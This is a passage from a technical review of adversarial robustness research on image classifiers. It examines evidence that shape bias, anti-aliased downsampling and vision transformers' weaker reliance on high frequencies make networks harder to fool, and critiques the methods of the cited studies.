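Researchers can also collect many existing networks and check whether those with a more human-like shape bias are harder to fool. But at the usual perturbation budgets, networks without adversarial training have close to zero accuracy under attack, so their robustness varies too little to correlate with shape bias. The three designs tested by Chen and colleagues showed this near-zero accuracy. Any correlation across the whole collection therefore mostly reflects the difference between networks with and without adversarial training.

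Suppose a collection has 100 networks with standard training and ten with adversarial training. The standard networks have an average shape bias of 25% (standard deviation 8 points) and zero robust accuracy. The adversarially trained networks have an average shape bias of 67% (standard deviation 3 points) and a robust accuracy of 35%. Shape bias doesn't predict robust accuracy within either group, but the correlation between the two over all 110 networks is about 0.84.

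Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack at L∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 instead of the 4/255 customary on ImageNet, which kept the networks' accuracies from clustering at zero. They tested 118 networks on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection that compares networks with biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with recordings from primate visual cortex, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones measure accuracy on unusual or distorted images.

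Average scores predicted robust accuracy only weakly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy between networks. The behavioural average explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest perturbation budget. The engineering average explained up to 27%, but its effect was not significant at a budget of 1/255. Individual behavioural benchmarks often correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

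Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages. Among the strongest were two that compare networks with neural responses to natural textures and three that use cue-conflict images to measure how often a network answers by shape. Hoak and colleagues conclude that tests of texture and shape selectivity are strong indicators of robustness. Their closing summary describes these tests as measuring a preference for texture over shape. But the cue-conflict scores rise with shape answers, so the positive correlation means that networks that answered more by shape tended to be harder to fool.

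There are several reasons to be careful with this result. About five of 106 unrelated benchmarks would reach the usual level of significance by chance. The three shape benchmarks use the same kind of image, so they don't independently confirm one another. The correlations also pool networks that differ in design, training data and clean accuracy. At tiny budgets, clean accuracy probably affects how many attacked images a network gets right, and better training recipes may raise both clean accuracy and shape recognition. A few adversarially trained networks could also produce much of the correlation, as in the example above.

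The choice of networks also matters. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNets, whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running on them. They suggest that the same gradient problem may have led earlier reports to overstate these networks' robustness.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, so differences in architecture could not confound the results. They ran all the tests themselves with the same image processing. Many correlations reported in earlier work disappeared. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy under PGD had no correlation with accuracy on most of the other test sets, and the trends among adversarially trained networks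 often differed from those among the rest. They conclude that none of the biases they studied explains how well a network generalises overall.

Even when networks share an architecture, their training methods can differ in many ways at once. The experiment by Mummadi and colleagues is a better template for a causal test, because its networks had the same architecture and similar clean accuracy but very different shape bias. Running AutoAttack on such networks at several small perturbation sizes would show whether shape bias protects networks that have not been adversarially trained.

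## Aliasing when networks shrink their feature maps

Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Every few layers, the network reduces the height and width of these grids, usually by half. ResNet-50 does this five times, going from 224×224 positions to 7×7. If done carelessly, this halving can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one, an error known as aliasing. Some researchers suspect that adversarial perturbations exploit aliasing. This would give the frequency explanation a concrete mechanism, because people would overlook a faint, fine pattern that reaches the network's deeper layers as a coarse one.

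### How a fine wave becomes a coarse one

By the sampling theorem, a grid of samples represents a signal without ambiguity when every wave in the signal has a frequency below half the sampling rate. One sample per pixel can therefore represent waves of up to half a cycle per pixel. Keeping only every second pixel lowers the limit to a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and waves above the new limit appear as lower-frequency waves.

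The table shows two waves over eight pixels. One completes 3/8 of a cycle per pixel, or 84 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and the other 1/8, or 28 cycles.

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 cycle per pixel | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1/8 cycle per pixel | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Cosine waves with frequencies of ⅛ and ⅜ cycles per pixel differ at every odd pixel, but both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6. A layer that keeps only the even pixels therefore gives the same output for both. In general, halving the grid this way maps frequencies f and ½ − f to the same frequency.

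The standard remedy is to blur before discarding pixels. The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which multiplies a wave of frequency f by cos²(πf). It keeps about 15% of the 3/8 wave and 85% of the 1/8 wave. The blur greatly weakens the false coarse wave but doesn't eliminate it, and it also removes some of the genuine one.

Convolutional networks mostly shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions or max pooling, neither of which includes a fixed blur. A convolution with a stride of two moves its filter two positions at a time, which gives the same result as computing every position and discarding every second one. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then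 discarding every second result. With windows of two, max pooling turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is shifted by one position, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Adding the [1, 2, 1]/4 blur between the two steps changes these outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

### What an attacker could gain from it

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) illustrates the suspected mechanism with a toy system that computes horizontal differences in brightness and discards every second row and column. A fine pattern with a budget of 16/255 changes the output drastically, although people can hardly see it. The attacker targets the pixels that are kept and uses the discarded ones to make the change less noticeable.

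Aliasing hides the perturbation but doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Suppose a network kept only every second row and column of the raw image. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can move each surviving pixel by ε whether the pattern is fine or coarse, so aliasing doesn't strengthen the attack. Under an L2 budget, three quarters of a smooth change's squared length falls on pixels that the network discards, so an attacker who changes only the surviving pixels can move them twice as far. If aliasing matters, removing it should help more against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. Real networks filter the image before they discard anything, so the size of this advantage will vary.

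### Whether trained networks avoid aliasing

A network could in principle learn its own blur, since a convolution can act as a low-pass filter. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, checked whether this happens in a ResNet-34 that classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. They compared the Fourier transform X of each feature map before shrinking with the transform X′ afterwards. Shrinking by a factor r gives

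X′ = (1/r²) Σᵢ Σⱼ X⁽ⁱʲ⁾

where X⁽ⁱʲ⁾ are the r² equal blocks of X. Halving therefore merges four frequencies into each one that remains. The researchers counted a block as a significant contributor when its magnitude exceeded a tenth of the largest value in X′. They called a component "tangled" when more than one block contributed.

Roughly half of the components in the shrunken maps were aliased, with a higher share in the deeper layers. Most of the aliased components were tangled. The total may be too high because the paper's rule counts only one block as a legitimate source, while a real-valued wave occupies two mirror positions that usually fall in different blocks. The rule would then label part of an unaliased coarse wave as aliased. The tangled components don't have this problem. The 2021 paper *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation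 Function* reports more high-frequency energy in the deeper feature maps of three networks, which supports the finding about depth.

Aliasing did not seem to hurt ordinary classification. The share of aliased components was almost identical for images the ResNet-34 classified correctly and images it misclassified. In a separate test, a 20-layer network learned to distinguish 400 wave frequencies in 32×32 images with 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of its intermediate components were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that a network spreads information over many channels, so later layers can still identify the wave.

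They also attacked the ResNet-34 with 100 steps of PGD at a range of L∞ budgets. The share of aliased components rose only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing did not appear to be the main weakness the attack exploited. The test is fairly insensitive, though, because a small perturbation could change the value of an already aliased component without changing that share.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, found that adversarially trained networks alias significantly less in their downsampling layers than ordinary networks. The lower aliasing could make these networks robust, or adversarial training could cause both separately, since it changes much else besides aliasing.

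### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang's method, often called blur pooling, inserts a fixed blur before each step that shrinks the feature maps. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The network also gave the same answer to two shifted copies of an image up to 2.1 points more often. Doubling the depth to ResNet-101 improved this consistency by only 0.6 points.

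These tests covered shifts and common corruptions, not gradient-based attacks. Zhang left the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet unchanged to save computation. That layer is the first to halve the resolution, and the finest detail of the input would alias there, so the experiments on these networks don't test the suspected mechanism where it would start.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that even in networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction up to 20% of the time on images unlike those seen in training. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) improved accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C by placing fixed low-pass filters at selected points in ResNet and EfficientNet. This result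 also concerns ordinary image corruption, not adversarial attacks.

### Cutting out high frequencies and the collapse of fast adversarial training

A blur lets some aliasing through, so *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an exact frequency cutoff. The method, FLC pooling, takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction and transforms the result back, which halves the map's height and width. In the worked example, it would keep the entire 1/8 wave and remove the 3/8 wave completely.

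Removing aliasing helped little with standard training. For a PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 7.2% to 10.0% with an L∞ budget of 1/255 and from 6.7% to 11.3% with an L2 budget of 0.5. The gain was slightly larger under L2, as the simple argument predicts, but the network still misclassified most attacked images, even at an L∞ budget one-eighth the usual size. The researchers concluded that removing aliasing doesn't make a network robust without adversarial training.

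Their main result concerns training on one-step adversarial images, which takes much less computation than training with PGD but can collapse through catastrophic overfitting, as in the amplitude-swap experiments. They report that aliasing increases when this collapse occurs. The table shows accuracy after one-step training at 8/255, with L∞ attacks at the same budget.

| Downsampling | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one-step | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
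|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| Standard, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% | 52.1% | 10.9% |
| Blur pooling | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 12.4% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% | 15.4% |

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the 36.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Accuracy under PGD was less than two points higher, at 38.4%. The network with standard downsampling shows the pattern typical of masking, with 90.4% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0% under AutoAttack.

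How much FLC pooling helps depends on whether the comparison network collapsed. On CIFAR-100, where no network collapsed, it gained 4.3 points over standard downsampling under L∞ and only 0.6 points under an L2 AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5. With a wider network on CIFAR-10, it gained 37 points over the collapsed version but only ten over a version that stopped training early and kept 28.5% accuracy. The results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the same style, are hard to use because the FLC network kept 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but 36.3% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

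A rise in aliasing at the collapse doesn't show that aliasing causes it. Blur pooling reduces aliasing but did not prevent the collapse. This could mean that aliasing must be removed entirely, or that FLC pooling works for another reason, such as giving later layers smoother signals. Grabinski and colleagues also cite methods that prevent the collapse without changing the downsampling, by flattening the loss or adjusting the length of the training perturbation. In *Aliasing and Adversarial Robust Generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) saw a strong increase in aliasing during robust overfitting, when continued adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on new images. They used the aliasing measurement to decide when to stop training, and it can be a useful warning sign even if aliasing isn't the cause.

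FLC pooling with one-step training was quick but not the most robust option. Under PGD, the PreAct-ResNet-18 kept 38.4%, against 40.4% for a network with standard downsampling trained on PGD images, which took more than three times as long per pass over the data. On ImageNet, FLC pooling with one-step training gave a ResNet-50 27.3% at a budget of 4/255. An earlier one-step method gave 26.2% and a PGD-trained network 29.2%. (The paper describes this attack as PGD in one place and AutoAttack in another.)

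### Removing the ripples as well

A sharp cut in frequency leaves ripples beside edges, as earlier filtering experiments showed. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduced these by fading the frequencies out gradually towards the cutoff. They multiply the frequency map in each direction by a Hamming window,

H(n) = α − (1 − α) · cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46

where n is the position along a line of N frequencies. The weight is 1 in the centre and about 0.09 at the edges.

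They trained networks on ImageNet without adversarial images and attacked them at an L∞ budget of 1/255. APGD is the adaptive form of PGD used in AutoAttack. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard network, then that of the version with ASAP pooling.

| Network | Clean | One-step attack | APGD | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6% → 69.5% | 21.2% → 36.4% | 0.01% → 0.31% | 34.4% → 40.3% |
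| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 77.1% | 36.0% → 57.7% | 0.07% → 0.67% | 40.8% → 50.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% → 78.1% | 38.7% → 59.6% | 0.04% → 1.32% | 46.1% → 53.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.4% → 66.8% | 14.3% → 25.6% | 0.00% → 0.29% | 34.1% → 35.1% |

Removing the aliasing from ResNet-50's downsampling raised accuracy by nearly 22 points under the one-step attack but by only 0.6 points under APGD, which still fooled the network on nearly every image at a quarter of the usual ImageNet perturbation budget. The one-step gain is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a capable attacker. The improvement on common corruptions is much more useful, though part of it could come from differences in training, because the standard networks used weights released with PyTorch, while the researchers trained the others themselves.

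The CIFAR-10 results with standard training look far better, but they are hard to interpret because the results table doesn't state the perturbation budget. Under APGD, ResNet-18 kept 72.5% accuracy with standard downsampling and 75.1% with ASAP pooling, while PreAct-ResNet-18 kept 68.8% and 68.0%. Accuracy this high without adversarial training suggests either a very small budget or an attack that was poor at finding effective perturbations. In the earlier FLC experiments, a PreAct-ResNet-18 kept only 7.2% under PGD at 1/255.

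Repeating one-step adversarial training with three random seeds showed that the collapse is irregular. For ResNet-18 at 8/255, standard downsampling averaged 21.1% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, while ASAP pooling averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6. For PreAct-ResNet-18, standard downsampling was stable and reached 32.5%, barely below ASAP pooling's 33.2%. On a wide ResNet, FLC pooling's accuracy under PGD varied by 11.8 points, which suggests that at least one run partly collapsed, while ASAP pooling stayed at 37.6% with a deviation of 0.2.

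### Structural changes alone

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba asked whether changes to a network's structure could protect it without adversarial training. Along with downsampling, they treated the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero after most convolutions, as a source of aliasing. Non-linear operations create new frequencies. Squaring a cosine, for example, doubles its frequency, since cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x. The ReLU behaves roughly like a fourth-degree polynomial, which can raise the highest frequency fourfold, beyond what the feature map's grid can represent.

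They therefore doubled the size of each feature map and blurred it before the ReLU, then reduced it again. They also added blurs around max pooling and before each reduction in size. Their quantile ReLU raises the values in a channel where necessary so that at least 60% stay above zero. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. The budgets are labeled 2 and 8 as in the paper, which doesn't define the unit for L2.

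| Defence | Clean | L∞, 2 | L∞, 8 | L2, 2 | L2, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| One blur of the input | 90.8% | 29.7% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% | 67.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 69.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial training and anti-aliasing in two of five blocks | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 74.6% | 38.3% |

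At the smaller budget, anti-aliasing alone raised accuracy under L∞ attacks by 50 points, far more than FLC pooling did with standard training. At the larger budget, almost all of that gain disappeared. Clean accuracy also fell, by six points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 points on TinyImageNet, from 66.6% to 48.5%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under L∞ PGD rose from 4.0% to 21.8% at a budget of 2 but only from 0.0% to 0.3% at 8.

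Combining anti-aliasing with adversarial training helped against L2 attacks and slightly hurt against L∞ attacks at the larger budget, as the simple argument about discarded pixels predicts. However, the adversarial training used L∞ perturbations, so the L2 test also measured how well that training carries over to another kind of attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking is not a concern because their changes are differentiable and work identically in training and testing, and because a network with unusable gradients could not have trained. This argument is too weak, since networks that collapse under one-step training are also differentiable and train without difficulty, yet their gradients mislead the attack. The researchers tested only with the one-step attack and PGD, not with a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack.

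Some of their L2 results look suspicious. A ResNet-50 with both defences had 57.0% accuracy on TinyImageNet without an attack, and 56.3%, 55.7% and 54.4% under one-step L2 attacks with budgets of 2, 4 and 8. Quadrupling the budget should normally reduce accuracy more than that. Under PGD, the same network kept 47.1% accuracy with an L2 budget of 8 and 15.5% with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On a 64×64 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an L∞ perturbation of that size has an L2 length of at most 3.5. If the L2 budget of 8 were on the same scale, it would include all of those perturbations, and accuracy could be higher under the L2 attack only if that attack had failed. The contradiction would disappear if the L2 budget were in a smaller unit, so the results can't be judged without knowing the unit.

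The source of the gain is also uncertain. On ResNet-50, blurring alone gave a much smaller gain than blurring with the quantile ReLU. The quantile ReLU distorts the signal less than a standard ReLU, but it also changes the function that the network computes, so its contribution may not all come from reduced aliasing.

### Random noise is an easier problem

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained ImageNet models on images with random Gaussian noise. Models with smaller input images and larger first-layer filters, including the larger patches of some transformers, generally fell less in the ranking. They also show that low-pass filtering before shrinking by a factor s reduces the noise energy at each output position to roughly 1/s² of its original value. Resizing an image from 384 to 224 pixels (s ≈ 1.71) therefore leaves about 34% of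 the noise energy.

They also trained ResNet-50s with different pooling in the first stage. Replacing max pooling with average pooling improved test accuracy under noise, but the gain differed a good deal between the two datasets. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on an aircraft dataset and from 26.1% to 26.8% on a bird dataset.

Average pooling reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel, so the average of four noise values has a quarter of the energy of each one. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move all four values by ε in the same direction, which moves their average by the full ε. This difference may explain why ASAP pooling raised ResNet-50's accuracy on common corruptions by ten points but its accuracy under APGD by less than one.

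### Attacks that do not need aliasing

Removing aliasing doesn't remove the low-frequency perturbations that Guo and colleagues used to fool ResNet-50. A 28×28 grid can represent these perturbations, so the network's first three halvings of resolution would not alias them. Its non-linear layers could still create higher frequencies that alias later, but the attack worked without a fine pattern in the input.

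AutoAttack's perturbations show a similar shift. After one-step training, they had fine structure against the network with standard downsampling but changed the image on a coarser scale against the network with FLC pooling. Even with adversarial training, the network with FLC pooling misclassified 63% of CIFAR-10 test images when they were attacked at the usual perturbation budget. Aliasing may be one way perturbations reach deeper layers, but there are other ways for attackers to exploit.

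The strongest evidence that structural changes alone can have a large effect is still Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's CIFAR-10 result at the smaller L∞ budget. Running AutoAttack on their networks, with the L2 budgets stated as lengths, would show how much of the gain is real. Measuring aliasing in the same networks before and after each structural change would show whether the gain follows the reduction in aliasing.

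## Whether transformers resist attacks because they ignore high frequencies

Vision transformers provide a different test of the frequency explanation because they classify images without the small sliding filters of a convolutional network. In 2021 several research groups reported that transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks, and some linked this to a weaker reliance on high frequencies. If they are right, changing the architecture can reduce both the reliance and the vulnerability, as the robustness claim predicts.

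A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, usually 16×16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then apply self-attention, which gives each token a weighted average of the contents of all the tokens:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

Self-attention averages the contents vⱼ of the tokens j, using weights aᵢⱼ that the network computes from the image. Averaging smooths a signal, but that alone does not show that self-attention is a low-pass filter or that it explains transformers' robustness.

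Attention averages over tokens, not pixels, so it doesn't selectively remove fine detail from a picture. A 224-pixel picture gives a 14×14 grid of tokens. Stripes one pixel wide look the same in every patch, so every token responds to them in the same way and averaging changes nothing. A wave with one cycle across the picture differs from patch to patch, and an average with equal weights removes it completely. Such an average keeps only the waves that complete a multiple of 14 cycles across the picture in each direction, whether they are coarse or fine. Real attention weights are unequal, but they still don't separate fine detail from coarse. If a transformer ignores fine detail, it must have learned to, for instance in the step that turns patches into tokens.

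### Filtering the attack

The evidence from 2021 concerns the features that transformers learn, not a filter built into attention. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 40 steps of PGD. They then applied the DCT to each perturbation, kept part of its frequencies and added the result to the clean picture. The low-pass version kept the lowest 32×32 of the 224×224 frequencies, and the high-pass version kept a 192×192 block of high ones.

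They also tested two hybrids. One feeds a transformer features from a ResNet-50 instead of raw patches. The other, T2T-ViT, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer layers, which helps it learn local structure such as edges. The table shows accuracy under parts of a perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, or about 2.6/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at a tenth of that budget.

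| Network | Clean | Low part only | High part only | Whole perturbation | AutoAttack, 0.26/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet-50 features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 27.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50-32x4d (convolutional) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 13.2% |

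When only the high-frequency part of the attack was added to the images, the pure transformer was ten times as accurate as the ResNet. Both hybrids classified clean images better than the pure transformer but lacked most of its resistance to the high-frequency part. Shao and colleagues conclude that convolutional and token-merging modules learn high-frequency patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

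ViT-B/16 lost about 20 points to the low-frequency part, while the hybrid on ResNet features lost five. The pure transformer seems to be somewhat less vulnerable at high frequencies but more vulnerable at low ones.

Like the earlier tests that split finished perturbations into bands, this one can't separate a network's sensitivity to a band from the amount of perturbation the attack put there. The two filters also differ in size, with 2% of the frequencies in the low block, 73% in the high block, and a quarter in neither.

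The full perturbation left ViT-B/16 with 0.9% accuracy, even at a budget below the usual 4/255. The model's advantage in one frequency band therefore gave it almost no protection against an attacker who could use every band.

The comparison of whole perturbations is also flawed at smaller budgets. In the frequency experiment, the unfiltered results for ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention, match the paper's AutoAttack results, while those for the transformers match its results under PGD, a weaker attack. At a budget of 0.26/255, the experiment lists ConvNeXt-S at 15.9% accuracy, but the paper elsewhere reports 42.4% under PGD, which is much closer to ViT-B/16's 48.9%.

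Training also made a large difference. Shao and colleagues report AutoAttack results for three transformers with essentially the same ViT-B/16 design. At 0.26/255, the one trained only on ImageNet with strong data augmentation (DeiT-B) kept 20.4%, the one pretrained on a larger dataset kept 39.8%, and the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, kept 59.8%. This 39-point range is wider than the 27-point gap between the pretrained transformer and the ResNet.

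Some transformers were less robust than the ResNet. Four Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows of neighbouring patches, kept between 2.4% and 7.9% accuracy under the same attack. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the windows, which restrict attention to local structure.

### Filtering the picture

Another way to compare the two families is to filter clean images and measure the remaining accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) did this with low-pass and high-pass filters of many widths, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

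As the low-pass filter narrowed, accuracy fell more sharply for convolutional networks than for transformers. A ResNet-50 pretrained on about 940 million tagged photographs scored 96.3% on unfiltered images and ViT-L/16 scored 89.3%, but the transformer overtook the ResNet once the filter removed enough detail. Under high-pass filtering, the transformers' accuracy fell most steeply. MLP-Mixer behaved like the convolutional networks.

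These results are better evidence that convolutional networks rely on high frequencies than that transformers do, but they could again be partly due to filtered images looking unfamiliar. The transformers and ResNets also differed in training data and augmentation, either of which could affect how well they handle blur. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that such factors are nearly impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

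### Why small filters might favour fine detail

A possible cause of the difference lies in the convolutions. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, start from the Fourier uncertainty principle, which says that a signal can't be narrow in both space and frequency. In one dimension,

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π)

where Δx and Δf are the standard deviations of the signal's energy in space and in frequency. A filter with a spread of one pixel must have a spread of at least 0.08 cycles per pixel. That is about 2.5 cycles across a CIFAR-10 picture and 18 across an ImageNet one. A filter as wide as the picture can respond to a single coarse wave, but a 3×3 filter always responds to a broad range.

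Responding to a broad range of frequencies doesn't by itself make a small filter favor high ones. The blur [1, 2, 1]/4, for example, responds most strongly to the coarsest waves, and stacking copies of it narrows the range of frequencies that pass through. One such blur passes half the amplitude of a wave four pixels long, and ten in a row pass about 0.1%. A deep network of small filters could therefore learn to ignore fine detail.

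The argument is about where training does lead. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data equally well, and the architecture influences which of them gradient descent finds, an effect known as implicit bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues build on earlier theory for networks without non-linear steps, whose layers combine into a single linear filter β. With filters as wide as the picture, training favours a β that uses few frequencies, though not particularly high or low ones. They argue that shrinking the filters moves more of β's energy to high frequencies. Their proof sketch relies on the inequality

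‖β̂‖₂ ≤ ∏ₗ ‖ŵₗ‖₂

where ŵₗ is the Fourier transform of layer l's filter and β̂ that of the combined filter. This sets an upper limit on the total size of β̂, and a higher limit doesn't by itself mean that β̂ has more high-frequency energy. The experiments therefore carry most of the argument.

They trained four kinds of small network on CIFAR-10:

- fully connected networks, in which every unit sees the whole picture
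- convolutional networks with filters as wide as the picture
- convolutional networks with small filters
- locally connected networks, which have small filters but learn separate weights for every position

PGD perturbations leaned towards high frequencies for the small-filter convolutional networks, and more so for deeper ones. The locally connected networks, which also have small filters but don't reuse them across the image, showed much less of this, so the effect depended on filter reuse as well as filter size. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, so the data matter as well as the architecture.

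A second experiment tested which cues each architecture could learn. The researchers gave each class its own faint random pattern, confined to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test picture of that class. A network that learned the patterns could score close to 100%. The table shows test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Similar networks scored 35–41% without the patterns.

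| Network | Low-frequency cue | Medium-frequency cue | High-frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width filters, shared weights | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All the networks learned the low-frequency cue, but only the one with small shared filters made full use of the higher-frequency cues. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled the cues and changed little besides the architecture. But the networks were linear and the images small, and the planted cues were far more reliable than the fine detail in real photographs.

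The researchers then trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 pixels. The perturbations for all three had more energy at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18, and larger patches moved the energy lower. The step that turns patches into tokens is itself a convolution, since it applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights moved the energy lower still. (The main text says that training of the ResNet stopped at about 80% accuracy, to match the transformers, but a table in the supplement lists it at 92%.)

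Yet PGD fooled the ResNet-18 on every image and each of the six transformers on at least 99.7% of them. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that avoiding convolutions reduces the bias toward high frequencies but not the vulnerability to attack.

Weight sharing could also make a network easier to fool for reasons unrelated to frequency. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to tell apart two pictures, one with a vertical black stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an L2 change of 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 for the fully connected one and 27.8 for the transformer. The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated the stripe across the picture, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre. A convolutional network recognises a stripe anywhere, so an attacker can presumably add many faint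 ones whose effects add up. Benz and colleagues describe the link between weight sharing and vulnerability as vague, and an experiment with only two training pictures can't establish it.

### Matched training and larger budgets

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks that were trained differently. They instead compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and the transformer DeiT-S with about 22 million. They trained both for 100 passes over ImageNet, and the networks reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8% respectively.

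Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 35 points, rather than four, between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet-50 variant at the same budget. At 4/255, both networks scored 0%. The training setups were not fully matched, since DeiT-S still had its own optimiser and strong data augmentation, without which it overfits.

A budget of 0.26/255 is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding to whole values, as ordinary image files do, would erase the perturbation. Results at such budgets can still be used to rank networks, but they make a small difference in tolerance look large. The table shows how often 20 steps of PGD led to a wrong label in the tests by Benz and colleagues. The rates include pictures that the networks misclassified without an attack, which made up 7% of pictures for ResNet-50 and 14% and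 9% for the two transformers.

| L∞ budget | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | ViT-B/16, larger dataset first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 35.8% | 29.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.3/255 | 86.3% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 97.9% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| 1/255 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| 3/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The transformers lead the ResNet by around 20 points at 0.3/255 but by only two or three at 1/255. They do about as badly at 0.5/255 as the ResNet does at 0.3/255, so fooling them takes a perturbation roughly 1.7 times as large. This advantage is real but small, because the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 13 times 0.3/255.

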